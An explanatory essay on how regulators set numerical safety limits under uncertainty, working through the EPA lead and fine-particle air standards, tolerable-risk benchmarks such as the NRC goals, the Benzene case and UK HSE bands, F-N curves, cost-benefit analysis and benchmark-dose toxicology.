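# Turning protective aims into numerical limits when measurements are uncertain, and whether it can be done for frontier AI

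## The steps from a protective aim to a number

Laws that protect people from pollution or dangerous machinery usually state their aim in words, such as protecting public health, but an inspector needs a number to compare measurements against. Standard-setting is the process of turning the aim into that number. Regulators have done this for decades in fields such as air quality and nuclear power, and governments and developers are now attempting something similar for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time.

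The work follows much the same order in every field:

1. The protective aim is the general goal of a law or policy, in words.
2. The tolerable level is the amount of harm, or the probability of harm, that a decision-maker agrees to accept.
3. The link model connects that harm to a quantity that somebody can measure. It may be a dose-response curve or the sequence of failures that leads to an accident.
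4. The limit is the value of the measurable quantity that nobody may exceed.
5. The decision rule settles when to call a result compliant, given that the measurement is uncertain.

The protective aim and the tolerable level are value judgements. Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill at a given exposure, but their data cannot settle how many illnesses a country should accept. The link model is a scientific claim that new evidence can prove wrong. The limit follows from the tolerable level and the link model by arithmetic, although someone still has to choose which estimate to use when studies disagree. The decision rule involves both statistics and values. A statistician can work out how often a rule will pass a site that is over the limit or fail one that is under it, but choosing between those errors is a value judgement because different people bear the consequences of each.

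### The 2008 US standard for lead in air

In 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set an air standard for lead of 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Thirty years later, under a court order to review the standard, the agency cut it by 90% to 0.15 µg/m³, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010). The final rule, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008), gives the agency's reasoning and shows all five steps.

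The protective aim comes from the Clean Air Act, which requires a standard that, in the judgement of EPA's Administrator, is "requisite to protect the public health" while "allowing an adequate margin of safety". Courts have since held that the standard must be neither more nor less strict than necessary, that EPA may not consider cost in setting it, and that the margin must cover both inconclusive science and hazards that researchers have not yet identified. The Act does not require the standard to eliminate all risk.

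For the tolerable level, EPA focused on the IQ of young children because harm to the developing nervous system is among the best-documented effects of lead at low doses. Its scientists could not find an exposure they could confidently call harmless, so the agency could not simply set the limit just below the point where harm begins. Any limit above zero would leave some estimated loss, and public health practice had no accepted guideline for how much IQ loss is too much. The agency first proposed a range of 1 to 2 points and then settled on 2, partly because a single whole number is clearer than a range. This figure is the average loss from airborne lead among children exposed to air at the limit, typically those living near a source such as a smelter, rather than among all American children.

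EPA denied that it had found a loss of 2 points acceptable, and described the figure as an input to one particular calculation, with all that calculation's uncertainties. Its science advisers, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, objected. They considered a loss of 1 to 2 points "highly significant from a public health perspective" and wanted 99.5% of the population protected from it, whereas EPA was working with an average. EPA replied that it could not estimate the upper end of the distribution with any confidence, and that the average among the most exposed children should already correspond to a high percentile of all children, though it could not say which. The 2-point figure still functions as a tolerable level in the calculation. Changing it to 1 point, with everything else the same, lowers the limit to about 0.08 µg/m³.

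The link model has two parts. The first is the air-to-blood ratio, which is the rise in a child's blood lead, in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), for each extra µg/m³ of lead in the air. It covers lead that children swallow in dust as well as lead they breathe in, and EPA used a central value of 7. The second is the loss of IQ points for each extra µg/dL of blood lead. EPA used 1.75 points, the median of four analyses whose estimates ranged from 1.56 to 2.94. It chose those four because the children in them had average blood lead of 2.9 to 3.8 µg/dL, closer than other study groups to the 1.8 µg/dL typical of young American children at the time. Each extra µg/dL appears to do more damage when blood lead is low, so studies of heavily exposed children would have given too low an estimate for typical children.

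Multiplying the three numbers gives the estimated loss:

air lead × air-to-blood ratio × IQ points per µg/dL = 0.15 × 7 × 1.75 ≈ 1.8 points

Solving the same formula for air concentration gives 2 ÷ (7 × 1.75), or about 0.16 µg/m³, as the highest level that keeps the loss to 2 points. Of the levels EPA tabulated, 0.15 µg/m³ was the highest that kept the loss under 2 points at the central ratio.

### How the limit moves with the air-to-blood ratio

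The ratio of 7 was the most contested number in the calculation. The table gives EPA's estimates of average IQ loss for three ratios, all calculated with the slope of 1.75.

| Lead in air (µg/m³) | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 7 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.15 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.20 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
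| 0.30 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |

To hold the loss at exactly 2 points, the limit would have to be about 0.23 µg/m³ with a ratio of 5. Doubling the ratio to 10 would halve the limit to about 0.11 µg/m³.

EPA had proposed ratios between 3 and 7, focusing on 5. The advisers answered that the bottom of that range reflected the much dirtier air of earlier decades, and that 9 or 10 would better suit current conditions. EPA partly agreed, raising the range to between 5 and 10 and the central value to 7. It acknowledged that at a ratio of 10 the new limit would miss the 2-point target, but it put most weight on the central estimate because the whole calculation was so uncertain.

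EPA said the Act does not require it to find a protective level and then subtract an "adequate margin of safety". It had instead spread the margin over several choices, including its preference for steeper IQ slopes and a strict way of averaging measurements over time. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New EPA Lead Standard Significantly Improved to Protect Kids' Health* reports that John Balbus, the Fund's chief health scientist and a member of EPA's own advisory committee on children's health, welcomed the cut but held that the agency's analysis justified a lower number. His case was reasonable, because at the central values 0.15 is less than a tenth below 0.16. Nearly all of the margin therefore has to come from the other choices, and EPA did not quantify their contribution. The agency nonetheless kept the standard unchanged after its next review, in *Review of the National Ambient Air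 Quality Standards for Lead* (2016).

### What counts as compliance

A limit of 0.15 µg/m³ must also specify which particles to count and over what period. EPA counts lead in all suspended particles, rather than only in those of up to 10 micrometres. Samplers measure the smaller particles more consistently, but counting only those would leave out coarse dust that children also swallow. Near some sources, the two methods may differ by a factor of two.

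Monitoring staff average the readings within each month, then average each set of three consecutive months with equal weight. According to EPA's *Lead (2008) NAAQS Notes*, compliance depends on the highest of these rolling averages over three years. The area meets the standard if that average is 0.15 µg/m³ or less, so a single three-month average above that level is enough to fail.

The old standard used fixed calendar quarters, which could hide a pollution episode that straddled two of them. Suppose a site records 0.05 in January and February, 0.30 in March and April, and 0.05 in May and June. Each calendar quarter averages 0.13 and passes, but the rolling average for February to April is 0.22, which fails.

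The science advisers wanted a monthly average, because exposures as short as 30 days might do harm. EPA kept the three-month average, reasoning that children now take in airborne lead mainly through dust, which responds slowly to changes in the air. Its modelling suggested that indoor dust takes about four months to reach 90% of its full response to a rise in air lead. The drawback of the longer period is that a single month can exceed the limit while the average meets it. For example, monthly levels of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.10 (again invented) average just under the limit of 0.15.

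EPA compares the measured average directly with 0.15, subtracting nothing for measurement error. Some other regimes leave a gap, called a guard band, to allow for such error. EPA instead tries to control measurement error earlier, through quality requirements for the monitors.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

EPA's *Appendix A to Part 58* (2024) contains those quality requirements and distinguishes measurement errors from real differences in the air. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of uncertainty often does not reduce another.

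Random measurement error is scatter with no preferred direction. Two identical samplers side by side will return slightly different values for the same air, and monitoring staff use such pairs to estimate the scatter. For lead, EPA's goal is a scatter of no more than 20% of the average value. Averaging independent samples divides the scatter by the square root of the number of samples, so if single samples scatter by 20%, the average of 16 scatters by 5%.

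Systematic bias pushes every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Arsenic can cause such a bias in the X-ray method that EPA specifies for lead in finer particles. One of its signals almost exactly overlaps one of lead's, and an analyst who relies on that signal alone can mistake arsenic for lead. Auditors check for bias by sending laboratories filters that carry a known amount of lead. The goal is a bias of no more than 15%, but a bias that size can change the result near the limit. If the true average were 0.17 and the monitor read 15% low, it would report 0.14 and the site would pass. Declaring a site compliant when its true value is over the limit is called a false acceptance.

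Better measurements can describe real variation between people or places more exactly, but they can't reduce it. In 2003–04, a young American child at the 5th percentile had 0.7 µg/dL of lead in the blood, and one at the 95th percentile had 5.1 µg/dL. A regulator can decide whom in that range the limit should protect. The dispute over averages and the 99.5% was about this kind of choice.

Uncertainty about the link model is harder to quantify, because several models may fit the data. Schwartz and Pitcher (1989) related children's blood lead to sales of leaded petrol. EPA's advisers derived an air-to-blood ratio of 9 to 10 from that study, while an industry commenter derived 7.8, and EPA considered both methods sound. Hilts (2003) followed children near a Canadian smelter as its emissions fell and found a ratio of about 6, but families there had also been taught to keep dust down, which may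 explain some of the fall in blood lead. The IQ slope of 1.75 may understate the loss, because the slope appears to steepen as blood lead falls, and all four groups that EPA used had higher average blood lead than young American children generally.

In this case the link model is the least certain step. Averaging reduces random error in the monitors, and the goal for bias is 15%. But the limit varies by a factor of two across the range of ratios that EPA thought reasonable, and better monitors would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

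### Standard uncertainty and confidence intervals

Two terms recur wherever people quantify uncertainty. The general rules for using them in measurement come from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members include the main international standards bodies.

Standard uncertainty is the typical size of the error in a result, expressed as a standard deviation. If a laboratory reports 0.14 µg/m³ with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 µg/m³, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of such results will be within 0.01 µg/m³ of the true value and about 95% will be within 0.02 µg/m³.

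Analysts combine independent errors by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. The total is smaller than the plain sum because independent errors partly cancel. EPA's X-ray method combines errors this way. It assumes 5% for calibration and 5% for field sampling, and the error in reading the X-ray signal can range from 2% to over 100%. With a reading error of 10%, the total is √(5² + 5² + 10²), or about 12%. The largest error has the most effect on the total, so reducing the smaller ones helps little.

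A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time. For the laboratory above, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.16. The measured value is below the lead limit but the interval extends above it, and the site still passes under EPA's decision rule.

Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. EPA's 20% goal for scatter applies to the upper 90% confidence limit, so a monitoring organisation should be 90% confident that its true scatter is below 20%. To meet the goal, an organisation with few paired samples therefore needs closer agreement within each pair than one with many.

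An uncertainty interval accounts only for the errors included in its calculation. An interval calculated from the scatter of repeated samples leaves out any bias those samples share. Similarly, an interval for lead in air, however accurate, does not help determine whether the right air-to-blood ratio is 7 or 10.

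## Choosing how much harm to tolerate

EPA had no accepted guideline for how much IQ loss is too much, which made its choice of 2 points hard to defend. Regulators who deal with the risk of death do have several established ways of choosing a tolerable level. But the highest level these methods produce is about 70,000 times the lowest, partly because each method rests on a different idea of what makes a risk acceptable.

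### A share of the risk people already run

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986 that compare the risk from a reactor with the other risks its neighbours face. For people within a mile of the site, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

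In the United States of the 1980s, accidents killed roughly 5 people in 10,000 each year, and cancer killed roughly 20 in 10,000. The caps are therefore:

- prompt death: 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ a year, or 1 in 2 million
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ a year, or 1 in 500,000

The argument for this method is that such a small addition barely changes anyone's chance of dying. Suppose 100,000 people live near a reactor. About 200 of them die of cancer in an ordinary year, and a reactor at the cap would add one death every five years. Nobody could find that death in the records, because chance alone moves the yearly count by about 14 in either direction. An operator therefore has to calculate the risk from a model of possible accidents, and in practice engineers mostly use targets for how often a reactor core may be damaged.

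The 0.1% figure is harder to justify than the comparison itself, because the idea of a "small share" doesn't show which percentage is right. Many industry commenters said 0.1% would be difficult to achieve and wanted 1%, which would have made both caps ten times higher. The caps also depend on background risk, so if more people die in car crashes or from drug overdoses, the same percentage permits a more dangerous reactor.

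Another objection concerns consent. Much of the accident risk in the comparison comes from activities, such as driving, that people choose for their own benefit. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. His estimate was rough, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A reactor's neighbours may never have agreed to it, and most of its electricity may go to people who live elsewhere. Setting the limit at a low percentage reduces the neighbours' risk without giving them a say in it.

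The goals are not a regulation. The NRC says they have mainly influenced its guidelines for deciding whether to order safety improvements at existing plants.

### One in a million

A regulator can instead choose one fixed risk for everybody, whatever the background. The best-known figure is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime, which began as a specification for a laboratory test.

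In 1962, the US Congress allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to livestock if an approved test found no residue in the meat. As chemists improved their tests, "no residue" came to mean ever smaller amounts, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to specify how sensitive a test needed to be. In 1973, it proposed that a test should detect any residue that would give more than one person in 100 million cancer over a lifetime. Two researchers, Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan, had suggested that figure in 1961 as a definition of "virtual safety". The FDA's 1977 rule relaxed it to one in a million because the agency judged that the stricter figure would restrict drugs without much benefit to public health. Other programmes then borrowed the number. The Environmental Protection Agency's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, for example, generally aims for a lifetime cancer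 risk between one in a million and one in 10,000.

The level is low. If all 340 million or so Americans faced this level of risk from one substance, about 340 would develop cancer from it over 70 years, or roughly five a year.

A common objection is that the limit applies to one substance at a time, while people are exposed to many. A person exposed to 1,000 substances, each at the limit, would face a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is less than 1% of the ordinary lifetime risk of dying of cancer, so the objection is weak at this level. It is much stronger at the looser end of EPA's range, where 1,000 substances would add up to a risk of about 10%. It is also stronger where several polluters operate in one neighbourhood, or where one substance makes another more harmful.

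### Significant risk and the Benzene ruling

In 1980, the US Supreme Court considered how large a risk must be before a regulator may act on it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The Court struck down the limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The lead opinion held that OSHA must first show that the existing exposure poses a "significant risk".

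The opinion gave two examples but no firm threshold. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the opinion left OSHA to judge the cases between them. OSHA has since used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as a benchmark.

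OSHA uses the benchmark to decide whether it may regulate, but feasibility still determines how strict the limit is. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a calculation of risk. It estimated that about 95 in 1,000 workers would die of leukaemia after a working life of exposure at the old limit, and about 10 in 1,000 at the new one, which was still ten times the benchmark. A limit chosen this way depends on what industry can achieve as much as on how much risk workers should have to bear.

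Agencies still lose cases over wording of this kind. In 2026, a court vacated EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, finding that the agency's way of identifying an "unreasonable risk" exceeded its powers under chemicals law (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026).

### The UK's three bands

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two levels of risk rather than one. It set out this approach in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

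HSE sets the upper level of risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above that level, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

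The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose 200 workers each face a 1 in 20,000 chance of death a year, and a new ventilation system would halve that risk for 20 years. The system would prevent 200 × 0.000025 × 20 = 0.1 deaths on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a system costing £400,000, but an operator required to spend up to three times the benefit would have to install it. These figures are all invented, and the law does not fix a multiple.

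The tenfold difference between workers and the public partly answers the objection about consent, since workers receive wages and have at least some choice about the job. A weakness of the upper level for workers is that HSE based it on existing practice, using the risks that people in the most dangerous British occupations already ran. British workers now face an average risk of death at work well below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the upper level rarely constrains anyone. Most of the protection comes from the duty to keep reducing risk, which has no fixed number.

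The table puts all these levels on one scale. The conversions assume a 70-year lifetime, or 45 years for OSHA's benchmark.

| Level | Chance per million people per year |
|---|---|
| UK upper level, workers | 1,000 |
| UK upper level, public | 100 |
| OSHA benchmark for significant risk | 22 |
| NRC goal, fatal cancer | 2 |
| UK broadly acceptable level | 1 |
| NRC goal, prompt death | 0.5 |
| One in a million over a lifetime | 0.014 |

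The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. The UK's upper levels are the most risk that anyone should face, whereas one in a million over a lifetime is usually a level below which a regulator stops worrying. The lifetime figure also counts cancer cases rather than deaths and applies to a single substance, while HSE considers the risk from a whole workplace or site. But even the two levels that mark where concern ends are about 70 times apart, with HSE's at 1 in a million a year and the lifetime figure equivalent to 0.014 in a million a year. "One in a million" is therefore hard to interpret without the period and the source of the risk.

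### Accidents that kill many people at once

An individual's risk is the same whether ten people or ten thousand live beside a chemical plant, although an explosion would be far worse in the second case. Regulators therefore also use frequency-fatality curves, often called F-N curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a line on the same graph, and the plant's curve must stay below it. The line usually has the form:

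F = C ÷ Nᵃ

C sets how strict the line is overall, and the exponent a sets how much stricter it becomes as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2.

HSE's 2001 guidance says that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years at a single site. Analysts often extend that point into a line with a = 1, which gives C = 0.01. The Netherlands has used a guide value for hazardous sites with a = 2 and C = 0.001.

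| Deaths in one accident | UK point extended with a = 1 | Dutch guide value, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

A steeper line makes sense if a disaster does harm beyond the deaths, for instance by destroying a community or overwhelming its hospitals. The argument against it is that a hundred deaths in separate accidents are as bad as a hundred in one disaster, and money spent on preventing the rare disaster might have saved more lives if spent on preventing smaller accidents. The dispute matters most where the worst case is very large, as it is for dams and for the catastrophes that AI developers' risk levels are meant to cover. The evidence is also weakest in these cases, because no site has a record long enough to confirm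 a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year.

F-N lines have a further fault, which Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander analysed in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, even if the curve is far below the line everywhere else. Two invented plants illustrate the problem for the line with a = 1. The only possible accident at plant A kills 100 people once in 5,000 years, which is twice the permitted frequency, so A fails. Its average toll is 0.02 deaths a year. Plant B can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with yearly frequencies of 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001. Its curve touches the line at all four points without crossing it, so B passes, although its average toll is about 0.037 deaths a year and its worst accident kills ten times as many people as A's. A regulator can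 catch such cases by checking the average toll as well as the curve.

### Putting a price on risk reduction

In cost-benefit analysis, the regulator tightens the limit until the next step would cost more than it is worth. The level of harm that remains is a result of the analysis, not a tolerable level chosen at the start.

Analysts compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life. Despite its name, it measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, rather than what a person's life is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death. That is close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Economists estimate the value mainly from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs.

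An invented example shows why the regulator has to assess each cut separately. Cutting a pollutant from 12 units to 10 would save 100 lives for $500 million, or $5 million each. Cutting it further to 8 would save another 80 lives for $1.6 billion, or $20 million each. If the regulator values saving a life at $13 million, it should stop at 10. Assessing the two cuts together would give an average cost of under $12 million per life, and the regulator would wrongly approve both.

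The method's strength is that it shows when money would save more lives elsewhere. Its main weakness is how it handles distribution. A limit can pass the test because total benefits exceed total costs, even if the people who remain at risk are not the ones who save the money. Richer people will also pay more to avoid the same risk, so using each person's own willingness to pay would rank lives by income. US agencies generally avoid this by applying one average value to everybody, although doing so departs from the idea of relying on individual willingness to pay.

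### When the law forbids weighing cost

The statute determines whether a regulator may use this method. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider compliance costs when it sets national air quality standards. The Court reasoned that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and that the Clean Air Act's phrase "adequate margin of safety" did not do so.

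Other laws do take cost into account. The UK's test of gross disproportion requires an estimate of it. Since its 1996 amendments, the US Safe Drinking Water Act has required EPA to determine whether the benefits of a proposed limit justify its costs, and has let EPA choose a looser limit if they do not. EPA used that power in 2001 to set the limit for arsenic at 10 micrograms per litre, although it judged that water systems could feasibly reach 3. Even the Clean Air Act requires EPA to consider cost in some decisions. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to do so before deciding that it was "appropriate" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants.

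A ban on weighing cost stops polluters from arguing that protection is too expensive before anyone has established what protection requires. States consider cost later, when they decide which sources must cut their emissions and how quickly. Setting a limit is harder for pollutants that, like lead, have no known safe level, because EPA has to choose a limit above zero and the Clean Air Act does not specify how far above.

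### Fine particles, from 12 to 9

The US standard for fine particles shows how much room for judgement that leaves. It limits the annual average concentration of PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across that contribute to heart attacks and early deaths.

In 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA kept the limit at 12 µg/m³. Its science advisers were divided, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards. Some thought the evidence linking the particles to deaths was too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the average was already below the limit. EPA's Administrator sided with the first group, noting that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5 µg/m³, above the limit. That comparison gives little weight to studies of cleaner areas, which matter most in judging whether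 12 is low enough.

The Biden administration replaced the advisory committee's members in 2021 and reopened the question with newer studies. The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended between 8 and 10, and a minority considered 10 to 11 adequate. In 2024, EPA chose 9, the middle of the majority's range. The change came partly from new evidence and partly from a different view of how much uncertainty should count against acting. EPA did not calculate 9 from a tolerable number of deaths, whereas for lead it had the target of 2 IQ points.

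After the next change of administration, EPA said it would replace its own rule, then in November 2025 asked the court to cancel it instead, as Vargas (2026) describes in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*. The agency argued that its earlier scientific review had been too narrow and that it should have considered cost. On June 26, 2026, the court unanimously refused, holding that *Whitman* applies to revising a standard as well as to setting one.

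Twenty-five states and a coalition of business groups asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision. In the states' petition, the Kentucky Attorney General argues that *Whitman* covers only the choice of a number, and that EPA must weigh cost when it decides whether to reopen a standard ahead of schedule. The Attorney General also warns that a future Administrator could push the limit to zero risk if the margin of safety is purely a policy choice. That warning is overstated, because under *Whitman* a standard may be no stricter than necessary. But a court will struggle to enforce that restriction if EPA never states how much harm it is willing to tolerate.

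Even if EPA had weighed cost, it might not have set a looser limit. EPA calculates the costs and benefits of major rules even when it is not allowed to use them to choose the standard. It projected that this rule would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win*).

The limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November 2026, but EPA had not decided which areas fail it, the step that obliges states to plan reductions. In July, a federal judge ordered the agency to make those decisions (Guillén, 2026, *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*). EPA is appealing the order, which sets a deadline of early February 2027 (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). The agency still began consulting states in October on how it would classify them, and Jones (2026),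 in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reported no Supreme Court decision on whether to take the case.

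## From a tolerable effect to a permitted dose

For lead and fine particles, EPA could use studies of people who had already breathed them. Most chemicals in food and water have no such record, so toxicologists usually start from animal experiments. They work out a permitted dose in three steps:

1. They choose the critical effect, usually the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose and is relevant to people.
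2. They find a starting dose, at which that effect is absent or small in the animals.
3. They divide the starting dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

The result is a dose that a person could take in every day without appreciable risk. Agencies call it an acceptable or tolerable daily intake or, in the United States, a reference dose.

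Choosing the critical effect takes judgement, because a statistical test can show that a chemical changed something in a rat but not that the change would matter to a person. The effect with the lowest starting dose isn't always the best choice. For example, a rise in liver enzymes in the blood and the death of liver cells may reflect the same damage, and an assessor may reasonably prefer whichever has more precise data.

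### The highest dose with no observed effect

The traditional starting dose is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an experiment that produced no detectable harm. It depends heavily on how many animals the researchers used.

In an invented example, a chemical damages the kidneys of 2% of rats at 3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day), 20% at 10 and 60% at 30. Untreated rats never have this damage. With 10 rats at each dose, at least four in a group must have kidney damage for a standard significance test to detect an effect. The chance of seeing that many at 10 mg/kg/day is only 12%, so the researchers will probably report 10 as the NOAEL, although that dose harms one rat in five. With 50 rats at each dose, five damaged animals are enough, and the chance of seeing at least that many is 98%, so the researchers will probably report 3. The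 smaller study leads to a limit more than three times as high, which gives a manufacturer who wants a high limit a reason to prefer it.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) calculated how large an effect real studies of 11 substances could not rule out at the NOAEL (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). For the fungicide famoxadone, the upper bound was cataracts in an extra 29% of animals. For metalaxyl, another fungicide, it was a 260% change in the activity of a blood enzyme. The true effects may have been much smaller. Averaged over many studies, the estimated effect at the NOAEL is about 10% for harms that an animal either has or lacks, and about 5% for quantities such as body weight. The NOAEL method is therefore less lax on average than the worst cases suggest, but its result for any one chemical depends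 too much on the design of the experiment.

### The benchmark dose

The alternative is to decide first what size of effect to look for, and then estimate the dose that causes it. Toxicologists call that effect the benchmark response and the dose the benchmark dose. According to *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026), this approach has become the preferred method in regulatory risk assessment over the past two decades, endorsed by EPA, EFSA and the World Health Organization (WHO).

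For a harm that an animal either has or lacks, EFSA measures the response as extra risk:

extra risk = (share harmed at the dose − share harmed without it) ÷ (1 − share harmed without it)

If 10% of untreated animals develop a tumour, an extra risk of 10% means that 19% of treated animals do, because (0.19 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.10. EFSA normally uses 10% for such harms because most experiments cannot measure anything smaller.

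An analyst fits curves to the results at all the doses, rather than comparing each dose with the untreated group separately. Several curves may fit about equally well, so EFSA averages eight of them for yes-or-no harms and 16 for continuous measurements, giving more weight to those that fit better. Since 2022 it has recommended doing this with Bayesian statistics, which express what is known about the benchmark dose as a probability distribution. The starting dose is the lower confidence bound of that distribution, which the true benchmark dose has only a 5% chance of falling below.

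Using the lower bound means that manufacturers are not rewarded for weak studies. A small experiment gives a wide distribution with a low lower bound, which makes the limit stricter. A manufacturer who thinks the limit is too strict can pay for a better study.

The method still has trouble with very poor data, because the lower bound can fall so far that it reflects little except uncertainty. EFSA asks assessors to reconsider if the benchmark dose is more than 20 times its lower bound, or if the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower. More and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs have no basis in statistical theory and that nobody has tested them empirically. If a cut-off is exceeded, assessors may use the most likely benchmark dose or, as a last resort, return to the NOAEL. That last option is a weakness in the guidance, because the NOAEL is least reliable for this kind of study.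 EFSA at least requires assessors to report the full interval alongside whatever value they choose, and advises them not to enlarge the benchmark response afterwards to get a narrower interval.

Choosing the benchmark response is partly a value judgement, as was EPA's choice of 2 IQ points for lead. If harm rises in proportion to dose, halving the benchmark response halves the starting dose. For continuous measurements, EFSA tells assessors to pick a size of change that matters biologically, and not to base a limit on an effect if they cannot justify such a size for it.

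### From rats to drinking water

An invented example shows the rest of the calculation. A chemical reduces the number of red blood cells in rats, and toxicologists judge that a fall of 5% is the smallest that matters. The lower bound of the benchmark dose is 5 mg/kg/day. They divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

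5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg/day

To turn this dose into a limit for drinking water, the regulator needs a body weight, a daily intake of water and a share of the permitted dose to allow for water, since people may also take in the chemical through food and air. For a 70 kg adult who drinks 2 litres a day, with 20% of the dose allotted to water, the limit is:

0.05 × 70 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.35 mg per litre

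These last numbers affect the limit as directly as the toxicology does. Allotting 80% of the permitted dose to water would raise the limit to 1.4 mg per litre. Small children drink more for their weight, so a 10 kg child who drinks a litre a day at the original limit would take in 0.035 mg/kg/day, which is 70% of the permitted dose instead of the 20% allotted to water.

Toxicologists add further factors if the evidence has other gaps. If every dose in the experiment caused harm, they often divide the lowest one by 3 or 10 to estimate a harmless dose. They may also add a factor if the experiment was much shorter than a lifetime, or if nobody has tested the chemical's effects on development. EFSA applies the same factors to a benchmark dose as to a NOAEL because it considers the two methods about equally protective on average.

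### Stating what the limit protects

A permitted dose of 0.05 mg/kg/day is supposed to be safe for nearly everyone, but the calculation doesn't show how many people "nearly everyone" includes or how confident the toxicologists are. WHO's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017), from its International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), gives a method that requires three explicit choices:

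- the size of the effect in an individual
- the share of the population that may experience an effect of at least that size
- the level of confidence that the share will be no larger

For the invented chemical, the target might be 95% confidence that no more than 1% of people lose 5% or more of their red blood cells. The guidance calls this level of confidence "coverage".

The method replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution, based where possible on data about many chemicals. The distributions are lognormal, meaning the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. The table gives WHO's defaults for a chronic study in rats, assuming a 0.4 kg rat and a 70 kg person.

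| Adjustment | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in body size | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Other differences between rats and people | 1 | 3 |
| Human variation, protecting all but 5% of people | 5.0 | 14 |
| Human variation, protecting all but 1% | 9.7 | 42 |
| Human variation, protecting all but 0.1% | 20.4 | 143 |

The adjustment for body size is there because small animals generally tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram than large ones.

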